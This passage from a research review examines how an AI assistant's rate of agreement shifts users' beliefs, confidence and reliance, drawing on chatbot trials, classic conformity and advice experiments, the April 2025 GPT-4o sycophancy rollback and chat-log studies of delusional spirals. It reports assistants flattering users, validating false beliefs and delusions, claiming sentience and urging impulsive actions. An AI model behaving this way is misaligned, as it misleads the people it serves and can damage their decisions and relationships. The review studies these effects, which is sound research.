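Two rows of the table concern beliefs. After a month, people who had used the warm versions were more inclined to say that AI systems seem conscious. They were also more inclined to say that AI systems really are conscious, have feelings and experience pleasure and pain, although most still doubted it. A straight line fitted this second belief best and implies a rise of about 3.3 points per unit of *λ*, so the warmest version moved people furthest even though they liked it less than the moderate one. If the pattern is right, how much people like an assistant is a poor guide to how much it changes their beliefs.

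The evidence that beliefs about AI consciousness follow a straight line is weaker than the evidence that liking peaks. Kirk and colleagues had more than 37,000 ratings for each measure of liking, but they asked about consciousness only at the end, and the effect on the belief that AI really is conscious was fairly small. They could easily have missed a modest curve.

In the trial with a single conversation, warmth made no detectable difference to this belief (0.6 points). Kirk and colleagues conclude that only repeated conversations change what people think about AI in general. But the people who had one conversation answered a month after it, while those who had twenty answered at the end of a month of regular use. One conversation might have shifted the belief for a few days. The researchers also did not assign people at random between the two trials, so the different results could be due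 to how recent the conversations were or who took part, rather than the number of conversations.

### What carries over from warmth to agreement

These trials varied how warm the assistant was, not how much it agreed with users. An assistant talking about its feelings is closer to persuasion than to sycophancy, because it gives users a reason, though a bad one, to think that AI has feelings, whatever they believed before.

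The political conversations could have supplied more direct evidence, but Kirk and colleagues have not reported how people's opinions changed. The assistant argued for each policy, and people rated their support before and after. Kirk and colleagues also left the results of tasks on moral dilemmas and charitable donations for a separate paper. Splitting the political results by initial opinion would show whether warmth makes agreement more influential, because the assistant agreed with supporters of each policy and challenged its opponents at five levels of warmth.

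Steering the model to be warmer also made it agree more, raising its sycophancy score on standard tests from 36.9% at *λ* = −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. If the rise was steady, the versions in the trials scored between about 45% and 80%. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that researchers had retrained to sound friendlier. Because joking, emotional display and agreement all increased together in the steered model, it is unclear which of them people tired of at the top of the scale.

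The downturn did not clearly appear when researchers varied agreement itself. Naveed and Fain found that, on a five-point scale, people were 0.64 points less satisfied with the objective assistant than with the baseline one, and 0.52 points less satisfied than with the hard-sycophantic one. Satisfaction seems to level off here rather than peak and then fall. The trial of warmth, though, suggests that people initially prefer the more ingratiating assistant.

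So the location of the peak does not carry over to agreement, and agreement may not have a peak at all, but experiments on it still need to test more than two levels.

### Three weeks of advice from a sycophantic assistant

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed a personal problem with it in each of 12 sessions over three weeks. The 16 available topics involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support would often be unwarranted.

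All three assistants ran on GPT-4o. The model tends to agree even without being told to, so in the neutral version a second call to a model removed any validating language from its replies. The challenging version used a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions.

Compared with the neutral assistant, the sycophantic one had these effects:

| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations |
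|---|---|
| Gap between wanting advice from friends and family and wanting it from the AI | 0.19 smaller |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | 0.20 lower |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher (not significant) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher (not significant) |
| Certainty about one's own perspective | No significant difference |

The most important result, in the last row, is that people with the sycophantic assistant were more certain than people with the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than people with the neutral one. The visible change is at the low end of the agreement scale, as it was when Naveed and Fain counted opinions that moved away from neutral. Perhaps being challenged makes people doubt themselves, while agreement adds little to the confidence they already have.

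Sample size could also explain this. With roughly 340 people in each group, the study had the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 0.2 standard deviations or larger. Conlon and Schwardmann attributed a shift of about half that size to extra sycophancy, though that shift was in choices rather than certainty.

An additional experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, is relevant to the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied. After one conversation about a conflict, users of a sycophantic assistant blamed the other person no more than users of a neutral one did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This is some evidence that the gap Cheng and colleagues found came largely from disapproval, although blaming the other person is not quite the same as feeling that you were in the right.

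The effects on advice-seeking appeared early in the three weeks and persisted. Of the measures taken after every session, only participants' feeling that the assistant understood them grew. It grew faster with the sycophantic assistant, even though none of the assistants remembered earlier sessions. Certainty stayed flat or declined slightly. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three assistants briefly, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. It is unclear whether they would have made the same choice after twenty sessions.

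### The number of conversations as a second dose

A person can receive more agreement because an assistant agrees more in each conversation or because she talks to it more often. These two kinds of increase could affect her beliefs differently. For example, each increase in agreement per conversation might have about the same effect, while each additional conversation might have less effect than the last.

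No trial seems to have randomly assigned both the amount of agreement and the number of sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues varied agreement but scheduled 12 sessions for everyone who had an assistant. Kirk and colleagues gave some people one session and others twenty, but in separate trials, and they varied warmth rather than agreement. Other long studies varied something else. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked for advice on five days, but it compared personalised assistants with an unpersonalised one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) accounted for daily usage time over four weeks, but it measured loneliness, socialising and dependence on the chatbot, not opinions.

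Whether conversations add up depends largely on how much of each effect survives until the next one. Suppose every conversation shifts a belief by *e*, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift remains when the next conversation begins. After *n* conversations, the total is

*e*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) = *e*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*).

If nothing fades (*r* = 1), the total grows in a straight line. Otherwise it levels off at *e*/(1 − *r*).

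Research on persuasion offers a rough estimate of *r*. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot that presented social media favourably shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later, a loss of about 16% a week. At that rate, weekly conversations would eventually produce a shift about six times as large as one conversation does. The three-week figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.18, so the true loss could be much larger or close to zero. The chatbot was also not trying to agree with people, and an opinion that someone already held may fade more slowly than one a chatbot talked them into.

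The main experiment by Velez and colleagues is the longest test of repeated exposure. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against people's views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the subject received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

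This is weak evidence that repetition is useless, because very few people were exposed to much of it. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, usually in a few sentences, and 40% of people never encountered the subject. The effect may also have faded over time. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. This comparison is only suggestive, because people's own behaviour determined which group they were in.

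Counting sessions can greatly overstate how much agreement any one belief receives. The people who used a sycophantic assistant for three weeks had 12 sessions, but they could bring a new problem each time. If the assistant reassured someone on Friday about ending a friendship and on Monday about skipping sleep, each belief received agreement only once. The simulated users who became falsely certain had spent 100 rounds on one question. The closest real case is someone who takes the same quarrel to an assistant every evening, which the three-week trial was not designed to reproduce.

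## Earlier experiments that set the exact proportion of agreement

Most researchers who study chatbots write an instruction to the chatbot and, at best, measure afterwards how much agreement it produced. Psychologists working with questionnaires and simulated advisers could set the exact rate of agreement, at 60%, 80% or 90%. None of their experiments involved a chatbot, and the oldest date from the 1950s, so they are evidence about how people respond to agreement, not about any product. But they yield predictions about what would change if an assistant disagreed in one of every ten replies instead of never.

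### How much people like a stranger who agrees

In 1965 Donn Byrne and D. Nelson published *Attraction as a Linear Function of Proportion of Positive Reinforcements*. More than 150 people read an attitude questionnaire that a stranger had supposedly filled in. The researchers had actually filled it in to match a chosen share of the reader's own answers. They also varied how many attitudes it covered. According to *Top 5 Classic Studies in the Psychology of Attraction*, a teaching summary, the share of matching answers affected liking more than the number did, so people would like a stranger who agreed with them on 7 topics out of 10 more than one who agreed on 30 out of 200.

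The Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering Donn Byrne* gives the line that Byrne used to describe such results:

*Y* = 5.44*X* + 6.62.

*X* is the proportion of shared attitudes and *Y* is liking, on a scale from 2 to 14. Someone who agrees about everything scores 12.1, and someone who agrees nine times in ten scores 11.5. Each disagreement in ten, including the first, lowers the score by about half a point. Liking reaches the middle of the scale when the stranger shares only a quarter of the reader's attitudes, so people start out fairly well disposed.

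If belief also depended only on the proportion of agreement, talking to an assistant twice as often would not increase the effect, because the proportion would stay the same. But Byrne measured liking, and liking and belief can respond differently. In Kirk and colleagues' trial of warmth, liking peaked at a moderate setting, while belief in AI consciousness kept rising as warmth increased.

Later research also suggests that the straight-line relationship between agreement and liking is less general than it first appeared. Montoya and Horton (2013), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect*, combined 240 laboratory studies and found that the proportion of agreement mattered, but so did how central the attitudes were to the person holding them. Byrne thought that agreement works as a reward, which people come to associate with whoever provides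 it. The results better fit the idea that people treat agreement as information about the other person. On either account, objecting to someone's taste in films should reduce their liking for you less than objecting to their religion, a difference that a straight line averaged over topics doesn't show.

In *Implied Evaluation as a Mediator of the Attitude Similarity-Attraction Relationship*, Condon argued that agreement attracts people because it implies approval. People expected a stranger who shared their attitudes to like them, and this expectation accounted for the link between agreement and attraction. If Condon was right, an assistant could disagree once in ten replies and lose almost no goodwill, as long as the user still felt liked.

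### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

A person who can't check an adviser's answers can still notice how often the adviser agrees with her. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain why this is a sensible clue. Suppose she is right with probability *a*, the adviser is right with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent. On a question with two possible answers, they agree with probability

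*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80%-accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60%-accurate adviser on 54%. The more accurate adviser agrees more often, but a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement.

The formula implies that an assistant that agrees with this person 90% of the time is copying her or sharing her mistakes, since a perfect adviser would agree with her only 70% of the time. Even if all its objections are correct, the assistant still endorses two out of three of her errors.

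Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can tell a good adviser from one who merely agrees. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which contained more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. One of four virtual advisers then gave an opinion, and participants could revise their answer and their confidence. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no such feedback.

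In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' mistakes were independent of the participants' own. Accurate advisers had more influence than inaccurate ones, with or without feedback. For the second experiment, with another 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy by controlling how often each adviser agreed when the participant was right and when she was wrong:

| Adviser | Agreements per 7 correct answers | Agreements per 3 wrong answers | Accuracy | Agreement rate |
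|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 6.5 | 1.5 | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 5.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 5.5 | 2.5 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 4.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 60% |

Without feedback on the right answers, people rated advisers who often agreed with them as more competent, and accuracy made no detectable difference to their ratings. Accurate advisers did influence them slightly more, but agreement had a larger effect on influence. With feedback, accuracy had a larger effect than agreement, though people still gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them. The effect of agreement was not significantly smaller than it had been without feedback.

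The advisers who usually agreed were also more influential when they disagreed. So an assistant that objects in one reply out of ten may be more persuasive each time it objects than one that objects in four out of ten. Whether this helps users overall depends on how much more persuasive it is, because an adviser who objects half as often has to be twice as persuasive each time to correct the same number of mistakes.

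This result counts against the idea that people grow suspicious of agreement, at least at rates between 60% and 80%. Pescetelli and Yeung did not test higher rates, where suspicion seems more likely. Their participants also had no particular reason to suspect that an adviser was trying to please them, whereas many people now know that chatbots flatter.

### Agreement on questions people feel sure about

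Agreement should be a better clue to an adviser's quality when the person is sure of her own answer. In their third experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung compared three advisers. One agreed more often when participants were confident, one agreed more often when they were unsure, and the third's agreement didn't depend on their confidence. The researchers designed all three to have the same accuracy and overall agreement rate (58% by the paper's arithmetic, although the text gives 70%).

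Without feedback, people gave the highest ratings to the adviser who agreed with their confident answers. With feedback, they preferred the one who agreed when they were unsure, probably because that adviser gave them more new information. The evidence for the first result is weak, because the adviser who agreed when people were unsure came second rather than last, and the gap between first and second was not significant.

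Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, set how often a machine-learning model agreed with people. They asked 301 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. After each prediction, people saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. The first 20 cases were ones on which most people in a pilot study had confidently made the same prediction. Lu and Yin fixed the model's predictions in advance to match this majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. They kept its accuracy at 70% in all three conditions by making it contradict a mistaken majority as often as a correct one. The model's predictions matched people's own in 45%, 67% and 90% of cases, respectively.

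Everyone then judged the same 10 difficult cases with the same advice from the model. People who had experienced more agreement were more willing to switch to the model's answer, including when it was wrong. They also thought the model had been more accurate, although it had not. Reliance trended upwards across the three levels of agreement, but only the lowest and highest levels differed significantly, by 0.49 standard deviations in how often people switched to the model's answer.

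If that trend is linear, raising agreement by ten percentage points increases switching by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Comparing an assistant that never disagrees with one that disagrees once in ten replies would then require about 1,400 people per group for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference.

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's accuracy before the difficult cases. People relied more on a model that had been right 80% of the time than on one that had been right half the time, and its earlier agreement with them made no significant difference overall. This suggests that telling people a model's accuracy is an easy remedy, but the agreement rates in this experiment were only 50% and 80%. Half the original range should produce about half the original effect, and the experiment was only just large enough to detect an effect of that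 size. The remedy also requires an accuracy figure, which nobody can calculate for advice about a quarrel.

A third experiment held agreement at about two thirds and varied how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. People relied on the model less when it contradicted them on questions they felt sure about, but only if they had also felt sure on the questions where it agreed. This would mean that how much one objection in ten replies reduces reliance depends on which reply contains it. However, the groups ended up with slightly different agreement rates, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 of 402 people who had agreed with the model on at most 8 of 12 cases. Selecting people by what happened during the experiment weakens the benefit of random assignment.

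The 2024 paper *To Err Is AI!* described Lu and Yin's study as one of only a few on how people rely on AI when feedback is scarce.

By contrast, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) found in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* that the amount of agreement in a first round made almost no difference to how much people relied on an algorithm in the second. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested, with advice from the algorithm. In the first round, this advice matched their own prediction on 1, 5 or 9 of the 10 hardest cases.

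The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Lu and Yin varied agreement on questions people felt sure about, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on questions people found hard, where agreement is weaker evidence about the adviser. Fogliato and colleagues also told everyone that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, which may have had the same effect as revealing its accuracy. They analysed data from only 493 of the 862 people they recruited, because the rest failed attention checks.

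However, people whose predictions the algorithm had matched more often were more confident in their predictions, though only if they had not learned what happened to the defendants. Confidence is closer than reliance to the certainty that chatbot researchers measure. The result also suggests that an assistant could make people surer of themselves without making them more inclined to follow its advice.

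### What a single dissenter does

In the studies of advisers, the effects of each extra agreement or disagreement add up, but the psychologist Solomon Asch found a case in which one disagreement has a disproportionately large effect. His 1955 article describes placing a student in a group of seven to nine people who compared the lengths of lines. Everyone else in the group was working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 trials. People make mistakes on this task less than 1% of the time when alone, but the 123 students he tested went along with the group's wrong answer on 36.8% of those 12 trials.

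Errors increased with the number of people giving the wrong answer, but barely rose after the third. One such person had hardly any effect, two produced errors 13.6% of the time, and three produced errors 31.8% of the time. When one other person in the room gave the correct answer, errors fell to a quarter of their previous rate, or about 9%. (FORRT's *Conformity*, a textbook chapter, gives 5%.) Between 83% and 88% of the other people were still wrong, yet they had much less influence than three people who all agreed.

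The dissenter reduced participants' errors even when he was wrong. Errors fell to 9% when he chose a line that was more obviously wrong than the majority's, but by only about a third when his answer was wrong but closer to the truth than the majority's.

If Asch's result applied directly to an assistant, one objection in ten replies would remove most of the effect of the other nine. Byrne's linear relationship implies that it would remove about a tenth. But Asch's dissenter disagreed with the majority about the same line on the same trial. If an assistant objects to a user's tax plan and then endorses her views on nine other subjects, she has heard no dissent on those nine. A closer parallel would be ten replies about one claim, with the assistant disputing it in one of them. Even then, all ten replies come from a single source, so the user may see the objection as a change of mind rather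 than a second opinion.

Asch also measured what people said in front of others, which is not always what they believed. Some of the students who gave in had concluded that they were wrong, but others said they had not wanted to spoil his results. Someone alone with a chatbot has less reason to pretend to agree with it.

In another respect, an agreeable assistant is more like the ally than the majority. Someone whose friends and family all reject her idea is in the position of Asch's student, except that she may be wrong. If one supporter is enough to help her hold out, an assistant that sides with her could have a large effect even at a modest agreement rate. The effect would then be much smaller for someone whose friends already agree with her.

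Asch also tested the effect of losing an ally. In one version, the ally answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority. Errors rose to about the level of students who had never had an ally. When the ally instead left the room for an appointment, errors rose less, so some of his influence remained after he left. The effect of an AI assistant's earlier support might therefore weaken more if the assistant openly reversed its position than if the user stopped consulting it.

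## Evidence from assistants and platforms in everyday use

In all of these experiments, researchers chose how much agreement people received. In everyday use, the amount depends on how companies train their assistants and on what users tell the assistants.

### How much agreement people receive now

Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Of the 102 models, 73.5% leaned towards the user less than the baseline chatbot from the thirty-decision experiment did, and none leaned as far as that experiment's more sycophantic chatbot.

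The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the supporting share has had no significant trend since 2024 (−0.24 percentage points a year, p = 0.766). The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −1.8 to +1.3 points a year. Based on the slope for first replies in the same study, even a 1.3-point rise over a year would widen the gap between people with opposite leanings by less than 0.01 standard deviations.

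Two details of the method could hide a trend. Claude Sonnet 4, which did the rating, was no longer available after April 2026, so a newer model rated the later additions and may have counted arguments differently. When the rater found no arguments on either side, as in 27% of cases, Conlon and Schwardmann entered a supporting share of 50%, which pulls every model towards neutral. They concluded that current models are not sycophantic enough to make choices diverge. This is less certain for confidence, because that effect changed direction somewhere between the two experimental chatbots, and some of the 27 models that leaned further than the baseline chatbot may be past that point.

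Cheng and colleagues found much stronger agreement when they gave 11 models personal problems. In the version of their study published in *Science* in March 2026, they reported that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This sounds like a ratio, but the underlying figures are percentages and differences in percentage points:

| Prompts | Models endorsed the user's action | Human advisers endorsed it | Difference |
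|---|---|---|---|
| General advice questions | 87% | 39% | 48 points |
| Quarrels in which Reddit had blamed the poster | 51% | 0% | 51 points |
| Statements describing harmful actions | 47% | Not given | Unknown |

The 87% in the first row is the human rate plus the reported difference of 48 percentage points, so the models endorsed users more than twice as often as the human advisers did. A 48% relative increase would have given a rate of only 58%. The headline figure of 49 is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47, although Cheng and colleagues do not give that calculation. If the figure is that average, the calculation assumes that human advisers would never endorse any of the harmful actions.

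The human figures are not a neutral standard either. The 0% results from how the researchers picked the quarrels. The 39% comes from advice columnists and popular Reddit replies, which may be blunter than a friend would be. For the quarrels, Cheng and colleagues also told the models to say only whether the poster was in the wrong, so a model that would normally hedge had to take a side. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, and most of the models are now out of date.

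### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

For a few days in April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT agree more with nearly all its users. The company began releasing the update, a new version of GPT-4o, on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, the company changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

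The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model for replies users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's abilities and safety, asked in-house experts to try it, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. It recorded the users' ratings, which replies they preferred and how much they used the model. These results looked good, and OpenAI released the model even though some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI mentions no measure of what users believed.

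The episode doesn't show how much users' beliefs change as an assistant agrees with them more. OpenAI did not publish how much more often the new version agreed with people, and nobody surveyed users' beliefs before and after its release. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so their figures don't measure the new version's effects.

The A/B test was probably the best missed opportunity to measure how agreement affects beliefs. Two groups of real users had different versions at the same time, so a few questions could have compared how sure they were of their opinions at two levels of agreement. The withdrawal offered a much weaker comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users were due to get it later the same day. But a few hours is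 too short to detect a change in beliefs, paying users differ from free ones, and the new instructions had already made the model less agreeable for both groups.

### What conversation logs contain

Logs of real conversations record when an assistant agreed with a user, and sometimes what the user did next. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers, several of whom worked for Anthropic, looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, which they called "disempowerment potential". One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest.

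For beliefs, a mild rating meant, for example, that Claude had let a minor factual error pass. A moderate rating meant that it had validated a questionable belief, and a severe rating meant that it had confirmed a delusion or invented information. Severe cases were rare, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases among them. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief.

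Most often, users asked Claude to confirm a false belief, received confirmation and built on it. Claude seldom invented the belief itself. Most conversations that followed this pattern escalated. Some people then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most of these people still held the belief when the conversation ended.

The severity ratings combine how strongly Claude agreed with how far-fetched the belief was, so they can't be used to measure the amount of agreement alone. They are also rough. The rating model came within one level of a human rater in more than 95% of cases, but there were only four levels, so a rating of "moderate" would be within one level whether the human had chosen mild, moderate or severe.

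Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This is compatible with the flat trend across the 102 models, because those models all received the same messages, while Claude's users may have started to confide more, or different users may have started leaving ratings. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Users gave conversations with this potential a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and OpenAI had used this kind of feedback to train its withdrawn update.

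In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied much more extreme cases. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people, many from a support group, who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. A language model checked each message for 28 features, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. Its labels agreed moderately with those of human coders (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the coders agreed with one another only slightly more (0.61).

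More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed at least one of six signs of sycophancy, according to the paper's introduction. A figure caption gives more than 70%, perhaps because it counts each participant equally however much they wrote. Neither number measures how often the chatbots agreed with users, because one of the signs is summarising what the user has said, which an assistant might well do before disagreeing. The chatbots did this in 36% of messages. Another sign, telling users that they or their ideas have grand significance, appeared in 37.5% of messages and is much harder to defend.

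Moore and colleagues did not apply the same codes to ordinary users' conversations, so it is unclear whether these rates are unusual. They also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so everyone left in the sample had been affected, and the study can't show how the risk changes with the amount of agreement. That would require people who received different amounts, including some who received a great deal and came to no harm.

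### When firm beliefs produce agreement

Even a much larger collection of logs would leave the direction of cause and effect unclear, because people with firm views may draw more agreement out of an assistant, as they may have done in the thirty-decision experiment. This reverse causation can produce a misleading curve. Imagine that agreement has no effect on anyone's beliefs, and that an assistant gives in easily at first but then has little room to agree more:

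| How sure the user already was | Agreement the user drew out |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 80% | 87% |
| 90% | 89% |

A researcher who plotted certainty against agreement would see certainty rise slowly up to about 80% agreement and then sharply. Agreement would seem to become dangerous past that point, even though it had no effect on certainty.

Mehta and colleagues tried to separate the chatbot's influence on the person from the person's influence on the chatbot. They tested whether the chatbot's delusional messages helped predict the person's next messages, beyond what the person's own earlier messages predicted (a test of Granger causality). The chatbot's messages did help, and a model that left out their influence on the person fitted the logs significantly worse. But the person's immediate influence on the chatbot was much stronger (a coefficient of 5.68,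 compared with 1.25 in the other direction), although it faded faster. In these logs, users drew out much of the agreement they received.

Timing can't rule out a common cause. If a conversation turns to a secret mission, both sides become more likely to write something delusional. The labelling may also have inflated the link. The language model that labelled each message could see the previous three, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was.

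Another approach is to hold the user's side of the conversation fixed. *DelusionEval* (2026) built 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and used them to test current chatbots. The chatbots still behaved in ways typical of such spirals. Since they can all be given the same histories, differences between them can't come from differences between users. This method is good for comparing how much chatbots agree with users, but it can't measure the effect on users' beliefs, because no user is there to react.

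### Less agreement on Facebook

Measuring how people respond in everyday use requires an experiment that changes what they receive. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) ran one with 23,377 American users who had agreed to take part around the 2020 presidential election. For three months, Facebook showed some of them less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, reducing its share of their feeds from about 54% to about 36%.

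These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language. But the change had no measurable effect on any of eight planned measures of attitudes, including how extreme their political views were, how they felt about the other party and whether they believed false claims.

This is good evidence that moderately reducing like-minded content for a few months does little to political attitudes. It is weaker evidence about the whole curve, because the result fits a flat line but also fits a threshold anywhere above 54%, and the experiment did not test feeds that were 80% or 90% like-minded. Removing support may also do less than adding it, since someone who has spent years forming an opinion may keep it when her feed changes, even if the feed helped to form it.

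Facebook feeds and chatbots both adapt to the user, but a chatbot responds directly to a claim the user has just made. Posts from like-minded sources on Facebook often don't express agreement with anything. An uncle who votes the same way may mostly post holiday photos, and political posts made up only a small part of what people saw. Voters also hear about an election from many other sources, whereas a chatbot may be the only source to comment on a private quarrel. The Facebook result is therefore most relevant to familiar political issues, where Rathje and colleagues also found only modest effects from chatbots.

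### A release that could trace the curve

A company that planned to make its assistant less agreeable could learn the shape of the curve by releasing the change in stages. Suppose the current version sides with users on 75% of two-option test questions, and the company wants to reach 55%. It could assign users at random to four groups and survey all of them every four weeks:

| Group | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 |
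|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 75% | 75% | 65% | 55% |
| C | 75% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| D | 75% | 75% | 75% | 55% |

From week 5 to week 12, people would be using all three levels at the same time, so events in the news could not explain the differences between groups. Groups A and C would both be at 55% in weeks 9 to 12, but C would have been there for longer, which would show whether the effect builds up or fades. The analysis could use the equation

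*B* = *u* + *w* + *β*₆₅*D*₆₅ + *β*₅₅*D*₅₅ + *ε*.

*B* is how sure a person is in a given survey, *u* is that person's usual level, and *w* is any change that everyone shares in that period. *D*₆₅ is 1 when the person's assistant is set to 65% and 0 otherwise, and *D*₅₅ is the same for 55%. The coefficients *β*₆₅ and *β*₅₅ are the changes in certainty compared with 75% agreement. If the relationship is a straight line, *β*₅₅ will be twice *β*₆₅. If the two are equal and negative, the whole effect comes from agreement above 65%. If only *β*₅₅ differs from zero, raising agreement from 65% to 75% has no further effect.

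The survey would have to ask about things people discuss with the assistant. Questions about tax or immigration would miss most of the effect on someone who only asks about her job and her sister. Users could name a decision or disagreement on their minds at the start, say how sure they are about it, and rate their certainty again in each later survey. The company should also keep surveying people who stop using the assistant, since those who most dislike being contradicted may leave first. It should compare people by the version they were assigned, not by how much agreement they drew out of it.

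Such a study would need a lot of people. In the thirty-decision experiment, extra sycophancy moved each group's choices by about 0.09 standard deviations. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference half that size between two levels, the company would need about 4,000 people at each level, assuming that answers to the first and last surveys correlate at 0.7. Detecting a bend of the same size would take three times as many, or about 12,000 per level, because a bend is a difference between two differences. Four groups of that size would still be about one in 10,000 of the users ChatGPT had in April 2025.

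This design would not give anyone more agreement than they already get, which avoids the main ethical objection to running it. But it would not test agreement above 75%, where the withdrawn GPT-4o update may have been.

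## Who is moved most: expertise, stakes, topic and style

A staged release would trace an average curve, which could hide large differences between people. Agreement might move novices more than experts, or matter more in a family quarrel than in a tax calculation. Statisticians call a factor that changes an effect in this way a moderator. With two groups of users, the simplest model is

*E* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*d* + *b*₂*m* + *b*₃*dm*,

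where *d* is the dose of agreement and *m* is 1 for novices and 0 for experts. The coefficient *b*₂ raises or lowers the novices' whole line, whatever the assistant does. Only *b*₃ makes the line steeper, so that each extra unit of agreement moves novices further. One group can end up with more extreme views than another without being any more sensitive to agreement.

Detecting *b*₃ takes far more people than detecting an average effect. Suppose a sycophantic assistant raises certainty by 0.25 standard deviations in novices and 0.15 in experts, or 0.20 on average. An experimenter would need about 790 people for the usual 80% chance of detecting the average effect, but about 12,600 to detect the difference between the groups. That is 16 times as many, because the difference is half the size of the average and each group supplies only half the data.

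### Novices with a debugging problem

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts to fix two machine-learning programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. Each program contained four planted errors. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and worked with a high-sycophancy assistant on one and a low-sycophancy assistant on the other.

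Both assistants ran on GPT-4.1. After each question, a separate model that had the solutions listed the student's likely misconceptions and passed the list to the assistant. The high-sycophancy assistant had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs even if they were flawed, and never to correct them. The low-sycophancy assistant had no such instructions, and the list alone made it more likely to point out mistakes.

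Before and after each task, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Their ratings became significantly more accurate with the low-sycophancy assistant but not with the high-sycophancy one. The same was true of beliefs that were wrong at the start. Neither assistant significantly changed students' confidence in beliefs that were already right. Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the low-sycophancy assistant and 5% with the high-sycophancy one. Only seven of the 24 students described a difference between the assistants related to agreement.

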